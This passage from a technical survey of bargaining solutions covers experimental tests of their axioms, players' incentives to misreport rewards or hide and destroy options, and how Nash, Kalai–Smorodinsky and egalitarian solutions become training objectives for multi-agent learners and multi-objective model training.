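*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) reports an experiment with 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo, nearly all students. Pairs had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens, could chat freely, and earned real money from the eggs. The twelve treatments varied the number of eggs per hen, a tax on one player's earnings above a limit, and the number of hens each player would keep if the talks failed.

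About 86% of pairs reached an agreement, and 99% of the agreements used all the hens. When the two positions were identical, 94 of 105 pairs split the hens equally. The results clearly violated scale invariance. When one player's hens laid two eggs each and the other's laid one, the most common agreement gave 50 hens to the first player and 100 to the second, so that each earned 100 eggs.

Taxes that left the usual agreement available had no significant effect on earnings, which supports independence of irrelevant alternatives. To test individual monotonicity, Navarro and Veszteg used the two treatments in which the tax ruled out the usual agreement. Taxed players earned about 11 units less in these treatments, as the axiom requires. The difference was significant in both cities for one treatment but only in Tokyo for the other.

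The same regression gives mixed evidence on strong monotonicity. The taxed player's partner earned about 10 units more on average with the tax than without it, so removing the tax would enlarge the pair's options and make the partner worse off. But where pairs equalised their earnings, removing the tax helped both players. In one treatment, equal earnings were about 70 each with the tax and 100 each without it.

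Equal earnings were the most common outcome overall, even when one player could have earned more by walking out. In one treatment, if the players failed to agree, one would have kept hens worth 180 and the other hens worth 30. The Nash solution gives them 210 and 45, but the most common agreement was 100 each. On average, the "deal-me-out" rule came closest to the outcomes. Under this rule, the players earn equal amounts unless that leaves someone below their fallback, in which case that player gets the fallback and the other gets the rest. The egalitarian solution came next, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions did poorly.

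These results favour rules that satisfy monotonicity, but the players could see each other's earnings in money, which gave them the common unit that the egalitarian solution needs. The experiment does not show what people would do without such a unit.

Galeotti, Montero and Poulsen (2021), in *The Attraction and Compromise Effects in Bargaining*, directly tested the effect of adding options. In their first experiment, 272 participants played 22 games with changing partners. In each game, two players had two minutes to chat and agree on one of two or three fixed pairs of payoffs. If they did not agree, both got nothing. A second experiment with new participants repeated some of these games and added new ones, and about 128 pairs played most games.

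When the options were (40, 60) and (60, 40), pairs chose each 46% of the time. Adding (80, 20), which only 3% chose, raised agreement on (60, 40) to 55% and cut agreement on (40, 60) to 35%. With failed talks counted as zero, player 2's average payoff fell from 46.0 to 43.8 and player 1's rose to 49.6. In the second experiment, player 2's average fell from 45.7 to 44.4. Adding an option therefore hurt player 2 on average, contrary to strong monotonicity. The shift also contradicts independence of irrelevant alternatives, but the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution predicts its direction, because only player 1's ideal payoff rose.

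Equal payoffs explain much of the apparent disagreement between the two studies about irrelevant alternatives. When Galeotti and colleagues offered pairs a choice between (60, 60) and (40, 120), 92% chose (60, 60), although (40, 120) has the larger product. Adding a third option did not significantly raise agreement on either of the original two. The hens could always be divided so that earnings were nearly equal, so other options could have little effect. Near equality had a weaker effect than exact equality, since replacing (60, 60) with (65, 55) cut agreement on that option to 75%.

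None of the solutions explains one result in these experiments. Adding the option (55, 45) to (40, 120) and (65, 55) raised agreement on (65, 55) from 75% to 88% in the first experiment and from 72% to 89% in the second. Both players prefer (65, 55) to the added option, so with free disposal the feasible set is unchanged. Any rule that depends only on the feasible set and the disagreement point, monotone or not, predicts no effect.

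## Incentives to hide options and misreport rewards

So far the players' rewards have been common knowledge, but an arbitrator usually has to ask for them, and a player can lie. In the X, Y, Z example, suppose player 2's true rewards are 14 for X, 20 for Y and 15 for Z, while player 1 honestly reports 20, 0 and 15. If player 2 is also honest, the Nash solution selects X and player 2 gets 14. If player 2 reports that X is worth 10 or less, the solution selects Z and player 2 gets 15.

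A player gains by underreporting a reward whenever the higher reward would lower its payoff. Suppose player 2's payoff would fall if its reward for some outcome rose from a low value to a high one. If the true reward is high but player 2 reports the low value, the players reach the agreement that goes with the low value. None of player 2's true rewards is lower than the reported one, so it gets at least the payoff it would have had with the low reward, which is more than it would get by telling the truth.

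Under the egalitarian solution, an improvement in a player's rewards never lowers that player's payoff, but player 2 can still gain by lying. If player 2 reports truthfully, each player gets about 15.38, from a lottery with a 77% chance of X and a 23% chance of Y. If it reports 13.5 for X, its reported payoff falls to 15.09, as strong monotonicity requires. But the chance of Y rises to about 25%, and the new lottery is worth 15.47 under player 2's true rewards. By reporting slightly more than 13.3, it can get just under 15.5, the most possible this way. If it reports less than 13.3, the solution selects Z, which is worth 15.

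Player 2 gains much more by halving all its reported rewards, to 7, 10 and 7.5. Equalizing the reported gains then requires a lottery with a 43% chance of X and a 57% chance of Y. Measured by player 2's true rewards, this lottery is worth 17.4 to player 2, while player 1's payoff drops to 8.7. Dividing the rewards by ten instead gives player 2 about 19.4 and player 1 about 1.9. The Nash solution is scale invariant, so neither misreport changes its outcome.

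| What player 2 does | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth | 14 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| Reports 13.5 for X | 14 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Reports 10 for X | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Reports 0 for X and Z | 17 | 17 | 17 |
| Halves every reward | 14 | 15.4 | 17.4 |
| Claims a fallback worth 10 | 15 | 16.3 | 17.7 |
| Hides X | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The entries are player 2's true payoffs. Under Nash, player 2 can get at most the 17 in the fourth row by lying about X, Y and Z, provided it reports each as at least as good as disagreement. This is because midpoint domination guarantees player 1 at least 10, half of its ideal payoff, and player 2's true payoff is then at most 17. *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility* (Gómez 2003) describes this guarantee as partial protection against an opponent's false reports. The egalitarian solution has no such guarantee, since player 1's payoff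 falls towards zero as player 2 scales down its reported payoffs.

If both players can choose their units under the egalitarian solution, each does better by reporting still smaller payoffs, whatever the other reports, so no pair of reports is an equilibrium. In the tariff talks, the Union gets a lower tariff by reporting smaller payoffs, and the candidate gets a higher one the same way.

### Hiding an option

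Instead of misreporting a reward, player 2 may be able to hide an option that only it knows about. The players then bargain over a smaller set, but the rewards reported for the remaining options are true. Under the egalitarian solution with free disposal, removing an option never raises either player's payoff, so neither gains by hiding one. For example, if player 2 hides X, it gets 15 from Z, which is 0.38 less than if it reveals X.

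Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, hiding X raises player 2's payoff from 15.4 to 16. Without X, the agreement moves along the line from Z towards Y. Individual monotonicity does not prevent this, because hiding X lowers player 1's ideal payoff from 20 to 15.

The leximin version of the egalitarian solution also gives players a reason to hide options. When the feasible set is the rectangle from (0, 0) to (1, 0.5), adding an agreement worth (0, 1) cuts player 1's payoff from 1 to 2/3, so player 1 will hide that agreement if no one else knows of it. No Pareto-optimal rule is strongly monotone, so each one makes some player worse off in some problem when an option is added, and that player gains by keeping the option secret if it can.

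With two players, however, the other player then has a reason to reveal the option. If a Pareto-optimal rule gives player 2 less after an option appears, it must give player 1 more, since otherwise the old agreement would be better for player 2 and no worse for player 1. In the Nash example, player 1 gets 20 if X is revealed and 15 if it is not. Player 2 can therefore hide X only if player 1 cannot find it.

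### Acting less afraid of breakdown

Sometimes everyone knows how the players rank the outcomes, and only their attitudes to risk are private. In the tariff talks, for example, each side may not know how much the other fears a breakdown. Since risk aversion hurts a player under the Nash solution, each side wants to appear less risk-averse than it is.

Kıbrıs illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses a payoff function to report and the Nash solution then sets the tariff. The table gives his results for the Union's first three reports and adds a fourth report and the egalitarian solution.

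| Solution and candidate's report | Union reports 1 − t | √(1 − t) | 2(1 − t) | 0.5(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash, t | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Nash, √t | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Egalitarian, t | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Egalitarian, √t | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.17 |

Under the Nash solution, the candidate gets a higher tariff by reporting t than by reporting √t, whatever the Union reports. The Union likewise always gets a lower tariff by reporting 1 − t than by reporting √(1 − t), and multiplying its report by a constant makes no difference. Both sides therefore report rewards as if they were risk-neutral, and the tariff is one half.

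Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, proved the general result for two risk-averse players who divide a single good. Each player's dominant strategy, the one that is best whatever the other does, is to report the least risk-averse payoff function allowed, so the more risk-averse player misreports by more. The players then split the good equally, whatever their true attitudes to risk. A candidate whose true payoff is √t gains from this, because the tariff would be one third if both sides were honest.

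Under the egalitarian solution, each side still gains by acting risk-neutral when the scale of rewards is fixed, but the Union gains more by reporting its rewards on a smaller scale, as 0.5(1 − t).

Gómez points out that the dominance result depends on forbidding players to claim that they like risk. An arbitrator might impose that rule, but in an ordinary negotiation a player willing to lie has no reason to follow it. In his version, players may report any increasing payoff function, and if the reports produce a set that is not convex, a coin toss decides who gets everything. This game has many equilibria, and their efficient outcomes are those that both players, under their true preferences, like at least as much as the coin toss.

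One of Gómez's examples has the same frontier as the tariff talks when the candidate's payoff is √t. The coin toss is worth 1/2 to each side, so any tariff from 1/4 to 1/2 can result, depending on who commits first. Suppose the Union commits first and announces a risk-loving payoff function, under which a tariff of 1/4 is worth half as much as a tariff of zero. Because of midpoint domination, the Nash solution cannot set the tariff above 1/4 under this report. The candidate can do no better than accept 1/4, since its only alternative is the coin toss, which is worth the same to it.

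### Lying about which goods matter

When players divide several goods, they can also misreport which goods they prefer. No single report is then best against every report the other player might make, so researchers look for equilibria. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, studied two players who may report any concave, increasing payoff function, under a class of solutions that includes Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. He showed that one kind of equilibrium leads to the same outcome as a market in which each player starts with half of every good and they trade at prices that balance supply and demand.

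The two bakers with 12 kg of flour and 12 kg of sugar illustrate the argument. Baker 1 needs 1 kg of flour and 2 kg of sugar per batch, and baker 2 needs the reverse. If both goods cost 1 per kilogram, each baker's half of the stock is worth 12 and a batch costs 3, so each can afford 4 batches. Together they use all the flour and sugar.

Suppose baker 2 falsely reports that it cares only about the total weight of its goods. A solution with midpoint domination gives baker 2 at least half of its best reported payoff, so it gets at least 12 of the 24 kg. Baker 1 can then get at most 12 kg, whatever it reports. Its best 12 kg is 4 kg of flour and 8 kg of sugar, which makes 4 batches. The same reasoning applies to baker 2 if baker 1 tells the same lie. Many divisions give each baker 12 kg, so Sobel's game also lets the players propose how to break ties. They can settle on the division that gives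 each baker its best 12 kg, and then neither can gain by changing its report.

Baker 2 still loses when more sugar arrives, even with the false reports. If each baker then reports that only flour counts, each gets 6 kg of flour, and baker 2 drops to 3 batches.

In this equilibrium it makes no difference whether the players use Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky. Kıbrıs (2002), in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining*, extends the result to players who own their goods at the start and can refuse to trade. All rules that are Pareto optimal and leave no player worse off than at the start, judged by the reported payoffs, then have the same market equilibria. When the players report linear payoffs that match the market prices, they appear to have nothing to gain from trading, so a bargaining solution has no surplus to divide. Sobel, in *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism*,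 found equilibria of the same kind for relative utilitarianism with any number of players.

These results concern equilibria in which the players report linear payoffs, but other equilibria can exist. Extending the results to public goods, such as a road that everyone uses, requires further assumptions. Kıbrıs gives an example in which players in a linear equilibrium settle on an inefficient amount of the public good.

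### When each side knows one option

In the X, Y, Z example, player 2 can safely hide X because the players can fall back on Z. *On the Strategic Disclosure of Feasible Options in Bargaining* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2011) studies a case where hiding is risky. For example, two parties might be choosing a candidate for a job, where each privately knows of one suitable person.

In the basic model, each party knows one option, which gives it a reward of x and the other party 1 − x. Neither knows the other's option, but both know how likely each value of x is. They decide at the same time whether to reveal their options. If neither does, both get nothing. If one does, they adopt its option. If both do, they use a bargaining solution to choose one of the options or a lottery over them.

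Suppose player 1's option gives it a reward of only 0.1. Revealing the option secures that 0.1 if player 2 stays silent. But if player 2 reveals an option that gives player 1 a reward of 0.7, the Nash solution gives each player 0.5, so player 1 gets 0.2 less than if it had stayed silent. It would lose 0.3 under a coin toss between the two options and about 0.26 under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If player 2's option instead gives player 1 a reward of 0.3, the Nash solution selects that option anyway, so player 1 loses nothing by revealing its own. It would lose 0.1 under the coin toss and 0.05 under Kalai–Smorodinsky.

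The Nash solution therefore penalises disclosure least, and players hide fewer options under it. In the only symmetric equilibrium, each player reveals its option if the option's reward is at least a threshold that is always below one half. When all values of x are equally likely, the chances are as follows.

| Rule | Chance that a given player hides its option | Chance of no deal |
|---|---|---|
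| Nash | 18.3% | 3.3% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 22% | 4.8% |
| Coin toss between the revealed options | 23.6% | 5.6% |
| Whichever option gives one player the most | 29.3% | 8.6% |

Among the rules that de Clippel and Eliaz call regular, the Nash solution causes the least concealment and the last rule in the table causes the most. A regular rule is efficient given the revealed options, treats the players alike and satisfies a monotonicity condition, which requires that a player's payoff not fall if the revealed options change to ones that give that player more.

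This is consistent with the X, Y, Z result because De Clippel and Eliaz consider only options on the line where payoffs sum to 1. An option on that line can become better for player 2 only by becoming equally worse for player 1. In the X, Y, Z example, the improvement that hurts player 2 raises player 2's reward for X by 14 and leaves player 1's rewards unchanged. The options then have unequal totals, and Nash moves towards the one with the larger product. On the line, Nash and leximin both get as close as they can to equal payoffs, so there the finding supports equalising gains as much as it supports Nash. De Clippel and Eliaz note that when the frontier is not straight, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky can violate even this weaker monotonicity condition, and Nash is no longer the best regular rule in general.

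Requiring monotonicity has a drawback here too. Suppose a rule never uses lotteries and selects the revealed option that gives the worse-off player the most. Given the options (1/3, 2/3) and (1/2, 1/2), it picks the equal one. If the equal option becomes (3/4, 1/4), which is better for player 1, the rule switches to (1/3, 2/3) and player 1's payoff falls. This rule is therefore not monotone, but it has an equilibrium in which each player hides its option only 13.8% of the time, so the talks fail 1.9% of the time.

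Letting the players disclose their options later does not necessarily help them. If they can wait for each other, and delay reduces their payoffs, the lowest payoff at which a player reveals its option at once rises from 0.18 to 0.25 under the Nash solution. With all values of x equally likely, each player's expected payoff falls slightly, from 0.483 to 0.481. De Clippel and Eliaz (2015) conclude in *Strategic disclosure of feasible options* that a hard deadline for disclosure can make the parties better off in some circumstances.

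### Destroying options

A player may be able to destroy an option that it cannot hide. *Bargaining and Destructive Power* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 2007) gives the example of a firm and a union negotiating over pay and hours. While they talk, the workers can neglect the machines, which removes the agreements that are best for the firm. The firm can switch to a technology that needs long hours, which removes the agreements that are best for the workers.

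In their model, the two sides take turns. At each turn a player may delete a small part of the feasible set, up to a fixed area, and then propose an agreement. If the other side rejects it, the turn passes. To predict the outcome, Dasgupta and Maskin reason backwards:

1. Once the remaining set is a rectangle, one corner is best for both players, and they accept it.
2. Before that, each player does best by cutting away the other's favourite corner. The players have equal destructive power, so they would cut away nearly equal areas before reaching a rectangle.
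3. Both can foresee which corner this process would reach, so the first player proposes it and the other accepts.

The players destroy almost nothing, but the threat of destruction determines their agreement. The outcome is close to the efficient point where the area of the feasible set above the point equals the area to its right. The equal-area rule selects this point, so it describes what players with equal destructive power would agree on.

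On a triangle, this rule gives the same agreement as the Nash solution. In the X, Y, Z example with X worth 14 to player 2, it gives (17, 14.9). If player 1 can destroy twice as much per turn, the area above the agreement must be twice the area to its right, and the agreement moves to about (18.3, 14.5).

Dasgupta and Maskin replace independence of irrelevant alternatives with an axiom that neither player's payoff may rise if the set loses equal areas from the top and from the right. The axiom does not cover one-sided deletions, which can benefit the player who makes them. Starting from (17, 14.9), player 2 would gain about 0.7 if it could remove X completely before the talks began, because the agreement would move to about (13.1, 15.6). Under the egalitarian solution with free disposal, a player never gains by destroying options before the talks, for the same reason that it never gains by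 hiding them.

### What an arbitrator would have to check

Under the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and leximin solutions, an arbitrator needs a complete list of options and evidence that each one is feasible. The player who would gain from a missing option can help to find it. De Clippel and Eliaz assume evidence of feasibility, so the players in their model can conceal an option but cannot invent one. Under the egalitarian solution, nobody gains by concealing an option, so hidden options are less of a concern, but invented ones would still be a problem.

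Under all three solutions in the first table, the arbitrator also has to check how much a player values one outcome relative to another. Choices with real consequences can reveal this. If player 2 values X at 14, it prefers X to a 60% chance of Y, which is worth 12 to it, but it would prefer the gamble if it valued X at only 10. The same method can expose a false claim about a fallback, but only if there is a real chance that the player's choice will end the talks. A player whose fallback is really worth 10 should refuse a 45% chance of Y, which is worth 9, even when refusing means no deal.

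Halving every reward changes none of these choices, so no test of this kind can detect the lie that helps a player most under the egalitarian solution. An arbitrator who uses that solution must either rely on a measure the player does not control, such as audited earnings, or fix the units before anyone reports.

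## Choosing a solution for agents that learn to cooperate

A developer who trains several agents writes their rewards, so their preferences are already known. The developer still has to choose a bargaining solution and turn it into an objective that a learning algorithm can optimise. Routine steps, such as rescaling rewards or estimating what each agent gets without an agreement, can change which solution the agents reach and whether an improvement can hurt one of them.

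### From a rule to a trained policy

*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (Tossou, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2019) studies two agents that play the same small game for many rounds without knowing its rewards in advance. In one example, each agent gets 0.8 per round if both cooperate and 0.3 if both defect. If only agent 1 defects, it gets 1.8 and agent 2 gets 0. If only agent 2 defects, it gets 1.8 and agent 1 gets 0.1. Training the agents to reach a bargaining solution takes three steps.

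1. *Estimate returns and fallbacks.* The algorithm averages the rewards that follow each pair of actions and puts a confidence interval around each average, which narrows as the agents play more. The fallback is the maximin value, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the other does. Here it is 0.3, which an agent secures by always defecting.
2. *Optimise a welfare function.* A welfare function scores a joint policy by the returns it gives the agents. For the Nash solution it is the product of the gains, and for the egalitarian solution it is the smaller gain. Tossou and colleagues prove that the egalitarian solution never needs a mixture of more than two pairs of actions, so their algorithm can try every such mixture. In the example, agent 1 defects alone in about 49% of rounds and agent 2 in the rest. Each gets about 0.93 (they give 23/25), which beats the 0.8 from constant cooperation.
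3. *Deter deviation.* In a round where only agent 1 should defect, agent 2 gets 0 and could get 0.3 by defecting too. Agent 1 can threaten to defect for the next few rounds, which would hold agent 2 to 0.3 instead of 0.93. Each round of punishment costs agent 2 more than it gained, so one round is enough.

A developer who controls all the agents after deployment can skip the third step. In this game the choice between the two welfare functions hardly matters, because the Nash solution, about (0.91, 0.94), is close to the egalitarian one. Maximising the sum of the returns would be worse for agent 1, because agent 2 would defect alone in every round and agent 1 would get 0.1, less than its fallback.

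### Optimising a product or a minimum

Larger environments have too many joint policies to list, so neural networks represent the policies. Training repeatedly changes the networks' parameters along the gradient of the welfare function, the direction that raises it fastest.

For the Nash solution, developers usually maximise the logarithm of the product of the gains, which peaks at the same point as the product. Its gradient is the sum of ∇V<sub>i</sub>/(V<sub>i</sub> − d<sub>i</sub>) over the agents, so each agent's gradient is weighted by one over its gain, as in the update rule in *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (Gupta, Karabag and colleagues, 2025). An agent with a gain of 0.5 gets six times the weight of one with a gain of 3.

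These weights are unstable near the fallback. An agent with a gain of 0.01 has a weight of 100, but if a noisy estimate puts that gain at −0.01, the weight becomes −100 and the update lowers the agent's return. Maximising the product itself avoids the division, but two negative gains have a positive product, so training can drive two agents that start below their fallbacks further down.

*Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) trains one model on several losses. It first treats the losses as players that each control some of the parameters, and finds a Nash equilibrium of that game. It then starts bargaining from the equilibrium, using the losses there as the disagreement point. Every gain is zero at that point, so the exact weights on the losses would be infinite, and the method optimises a surrogate for the Nash objective.

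*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a version of Nash bargaining for training a language model on several reward signals at once. At each step, the algorithm weights each signal by about one over the improvement in that signal from the update. The fallback is the current model, so it changes at every step. The algorithm also keeps each weight between a minimum and a maximum, which can break the Nash solution's scale invariance. If the maximum is 10, every gain below 0.1 gets the same weight, and measuring one reward in a unit 100 times larger can push its gain into that range.

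The egalitarian objective involves no division. Its gradient is the gradient of the worst-off agent's return, so the size of the gains doesn't matter as long as the algorithm identifies who is worst off. But the objective is non-smooth, as Garrido-Merchán notes. In the game with agreements worth (15, 10) and (1, 11), let q be the probability of the first. Agent 1's return is 1 + 14q and agent 2's is 11 − q, so they are equal at q = 2/3. Just below that point agent 1 is worst off and the gradient is 14, while just above it agent 2 is worst off and the gradient is −1. With a step size of 0.01, q jumps up by 0.14 and then takes 14 steps to fall back, so agent 1's return keeps swinging between about 10.3 and 12.3. Smaller steps or a smoothed minimum reduce the swings.

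Max-min training also needs a tie-break, such as leximin, which maximizes the worst-off agent's return first and then the other agent's. Without one, the gradient is zero once the worst-off agent has all it can get, and the other agent's return depends on where training started.

### The loss in a published test game

Stastny and colleagues test learning agents in a repeated B-or-S game. The agents get rewards of (4, 1) if both play B, (2, 2) if both play S, and nothing if their actions differ. Suppose we replace agent 2's reward of 1 for B with a variable x, and the agents use a coin that both can see to play B together with probability p and S together otherwise. Agent 1's expected reward per round is then 2 + 2p, and agent 2's is 2 − (2 − x)p.

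Setting the derivative of the product to zero gives p = x/(2(2 − x)) for x up to 4/3, where p reaches 1. Agent 2's return is then 2 − x/2, so agent 2 loses half a unit for each unit its reward for B rises. The table assumes a fallback of (0, 0).

| Agent 2's reward for B | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (2, 2) | (2.67, 1.33) | (2, 2) |
| 1, the published game | (3, 1.5) | (3, 1.5) | (2, 2) |
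| 1.2 | (3.5, 1.4) | (3.11, 1.56) | (2, 2) |
| 1.33 | (4, 1.33) | (3.2, 1.6) | (2, 2) |
| 1.5 | (4, 1.5) | (3.33, 1.67) | (2, 2) |
| 1.8 | (4, 1.8) | (3.67, 1.83) | (2, 2) |

If a developer raises agent 2's reward for B from 1 to 1.33 and retrains the pair, agent 2's return falls from 1.5 to 1.33. This happens even when the optimiser works perfectly, though it looks like a bug in training. As the reward rises from 0 to 1.33, agent 2 loses a third of its return, which is the most it can lose if the agents share a coin and no outcome is worse than the fallback for either of them.

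The loss is more abrupt if the agents have no shared coin and cannot alternate. They then play S when x is slightly below 1 and B when it is slightly above, because the product of their returns is 4 for S and 4x for B. Raising x from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts agent 2's return from 2 to 1.01.

The egalitarian solution stays at (2, 2) throughout. At x = 1.8, agent 1 gives up 2 units so that agent 2 gets 0.2 more than it would from B.

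### Fallbacks and threats that depend on the rewards

Strong monotonicity assumes that the disagreement point stays the same. Learning algorithms often compute the fallback from the rewards, and then it can move.

In the B-or-S game, the maximin fallbacks are 4/3 for agent 1 and 2/3 for agent 2, and the egalitarian solution is about (2.44, 1.78). If agent 2's reward for B rises to 4/3, its maximin value rises to 0.8 and the solution moves to (2.4, 1.87), so agent 1 loses a little even under the egalitarian solution. The agent whose reward rose cannot lose this way. Its own maximin value never falls and the other agent's does not change, so if its return fell, its gain would fall too. The egalitarian solution equalizes gains, so the other agent's gain would also fall. Both agents would then be worse off than under the old agreement, which they can still reach.

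Threats cause a bigger problem. *Balancing Adaptability and Non-exploitability in Repeated Games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2021) restricts the egalitarian solution to agreements that agent 1 can enforce by punishing agent 2 for K rounds. An agreement worth u₂ per round to agent 2 is enforceable if K·u₂ exceeds, by some small margin, the most agent 2 can gain from a single deviation plus K times its maximin value.

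Suppose mutual cooperation gives each agent 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and an agent that defects alone gets 4 while the other gets 0. With K = 1, cooperation is enforceable because agent 2 gains 1 by defecting and then loses 2. If agent 2's reward for defecting alone rises to 6, it gains 3 by defecting and still loses only 2, so agent 1 can no longer enforce cooperation. In the best enforceable agreement with equal gains, the agents take turns defecting alone and get 2.4 each on average.

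Agent 2's return has fallen from 3 to 2.4 because its reward for a betrayal rose. The feasible set has grown, but (3, 3), the best of the agreements that were enforceable before, no longer is. Punishing for two rounds instead of one makes it enforceable again. A developer who relies on the egalitarian guarantee should therefore make punishments long enough that the enforceable set doesn't shrink when rewards rise.

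### What normalising rewards changes

Agents' rewards often differ in size by orders of magnitude, so developers divide each agent's return by the best return it could get. If each agent's fallback return is zero, maximising the smallest of these fractions gives the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, even if the developer thinks of it as egalitarian.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) proves this equivalence for a related problem, in which groups of people share one predictive model. Each group's gain is the reduction in its prediction error compared with a simple baseline. Maximising the smallest gain gives the egalitarian solution, or the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution if each gain is first divided by the group's best possible gain.

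An example that predicts income from age for workers in North Dakota shows why one might want to divide each group's gain by its largest possible gain. Non-white workers had about ten times as much potential improvement as white workers, so equal absolute gains would use up nearly all the white group's potential and at most about a tenth of the other group's. Minimising the largest shortfall from each group's best result favoured non-white workers too much. They got 82% of their possible gain, while the model served white workers worse than the baseline, by 74% of white workers' possible gain. With the division, both groups got 57% of their possible gain.

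Dividing each agent's return by its best return gives up strong monotonicity. In the B-or-S game, the best returns are 4 and 2, and dividing by them moves the agreement from (2, 2) to (3, 1.5). If agent 1's reward for B then rises from 4 to 8, its best return doubles and the agreement moves to (5.6, 1.4), so agent 2 gets less. This can also happen during training while the rewards stay fixed. When agent 1 discovers a better strategy, the estimate of its best return rises, and the target shifts to give agent 2 less.

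Keeping the divisors fixed prevents this. If the developer still divides by 4 and 2 after agent 1's reward for B doubles, the agreement is (3.5, 1.75) and both agents gain. Fixed divisors are the weights of a proportional solution, which is strongly monotone.

Dividing by the current best return does keep the outcome independent of units, although Garrido-Merchán's summary table wrongly lists Kalai–Smorodinsky as not scale invariant.

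Normalising and then adding the returns is riskier. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* argues against choosing a compromise this way because it can leave an agent worse off than with no compromise. In the game from Tossou and colleagues, for example, both agents have a highest reward of 1.8, so dividing by it doesn't change which outcome has the highest sum, and that outcome leaves agent 1 with 0.1.

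#### Rewards learned from comparisons

None of these divisions helps if the reward function has the wrong curvature. Gupta and colleagues point out that this can happen when developers fit a reward function to people's comparisons between outcomes, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A fitted function may rank the outcomes correctly but misrepresent how much better one is than another.

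In their example, two agents choose a number x between 0 and 1. Agent 1's loss is x², agent 2's is (1 − x)², and each has a loss of 1 if they fail to agree. The Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions are all x = 1/2. If agent 1's loss is recorded as x⁴, which ranks the options in the same order, the Nash solution moves to about 0.60 and the other two to about 0.62. All three moves hurt agent 1, which prefers 0.

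Gupta and colleagues propose a method that uses only the direction in which each agent would like to move, weighted by the distance to its favourite option. It selects 1/2 in both versions. The method doesn't need comparable payoffs, but it needs a meaningful measure of distance between options. If the agents instead describe each option x by y = x², the midpoint between their favourites is y = 1/2, which is x = 0.71 (rounded). For the parameters of a neural network, where many settings produce the same behaviour, any particular measure of distance would be hard to justify.

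### What it costs to learn the egalitarian solution

*Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents the egalitarian solution as a better target for repeated games than the Nash equilibrium. In the game from Tossou and colleagues, the Nash equilibrium of a single round gives each player a reward of 0.3, while the egalitarian solution gives each about 0.93.

Learning the egalitarian solution takes longer than ordinary reinforcement learning. Regret is the reward an algorithm loses over T rounds compared with playing the target solution from the start. For a single learner in an environment of this kind, regret typically grows in proportion to √T. Tossou and colleagues' algorithm has regret of about T<sup>2/3</sup>, and they prove that no algorithm can do much better. Ignoring constants, regret over a million rounds would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

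The cause is the leximin tie-break, which can make the target jump when a reward changes slightly. Suppose agent 1 gets 1/2 whatever happens and agent 2 can get up to 1, so the target is (1/2, 1). If one pair of actions actually gives (1/2 + ε, 1/2 + ε), the target moves there. The agents need about 1/ε² rounds of testing to detect the difference. If they skip the test, agent 1 may lose ε in every round. With a million rounds and ε = 0.01, the test takes about 10,000 rounds, and agent 1 may lose about 10,000 in total reward without it.

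Their algorithm limits the damage by playing the action that is best for one agent as long as the other stays within a small margin of its egalitarian value. The margin shrinks as the estimates improve. Keeping a fixed margin after training would also help, since it would prevent one agent from giving up half its reward so that another could gain 0.005. But it wouldn't restore strong monotonicity, because the target would still jump once an improvement exceeded the margin.

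#### Opponents that refuse to share

DiGiovanni and Tewari note that this learner is guaranteed to cooperate only with a copy of itself. Their own algorithm, LAFF (Lead and Follow Fairly), is for playing against unknown opponents. In their main example, the game of Chicken, each agent gets 0.5 if both yield. If one insists and the other yields, they get 1 and 0.25, and if both insist they get nothing. Under the egalitarian solution, a coin toss decides who insists, which gives each agent an average of 0.625.

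An agent that always plays its best response is easy to exploit here. If its opponent always insists, the agent's best response is to yield, and the opponent gets 1. LAFF begins by learning a best response but checks whether playing it earns at least a fair amount. If not, LAFF plays its half of the coin-toss agreement. Against an opponent that always insists, LAFF then gets only 0.125 per round instead of the 0.25 it would get by yielding, but the opponent gets 0.5, which is less than the 0.625 it would get by cooperating.

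DiGiovanni and Tewari prove that, with high probability, LAFF's regret against several classes of opponent grows no faster than that of the single-agent learner inside it. An opponent that tries to exploit LAFF does worse than it would under the fair agreement, by an amount proportional to the number of rounds. The proof assumes that both agents know all the rewards. LAFF also gives the egalitarian solution only to opponents that hold out for it. Against an opponent that simply gives the best response, LAFF insists every time and takes 1.

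Later work reaches cooperation without a welfare function. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) studies learners whose opponents react to past play. When all players use the paper's algorithms, they can learn certain equilibria of the repeated game, and in experiments they reach more cooperative outcomes in games such as Stag Hunt. Both players prefer the same equilibrium in Stag Hunt, so they have nothing to bargain over, but in the B-or-S game they would still need a rule for choosing between B and S.

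### Agents with different welfare functions

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues tested what happens when agents follow different rules. They used the repeated B-or-S game and a game in which two agents collect coins on a grid. The agents can collect a cooperation coin only by stepping onto it together, and one of them benefits more from it. Only the agent whose colour matches the second coin can collect it. Always taking the cooperation coin gives the highest total reward, but the outcome is more equal if the disadvantaged agent sometimes takes the other coin.

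Each agent learned a joint policy that maximised a welfare function and a punishment policy to use if the other agent deviated. One welfare function was the sum of the returns, and the other subtracted a penalty for inequality. The researchers then paired agents from separate training runs and scored each pair from 0, for a complete failure to cooperate, to 1, for the best result under at least one of the welfare functions. The table gives the scores in the coin game.

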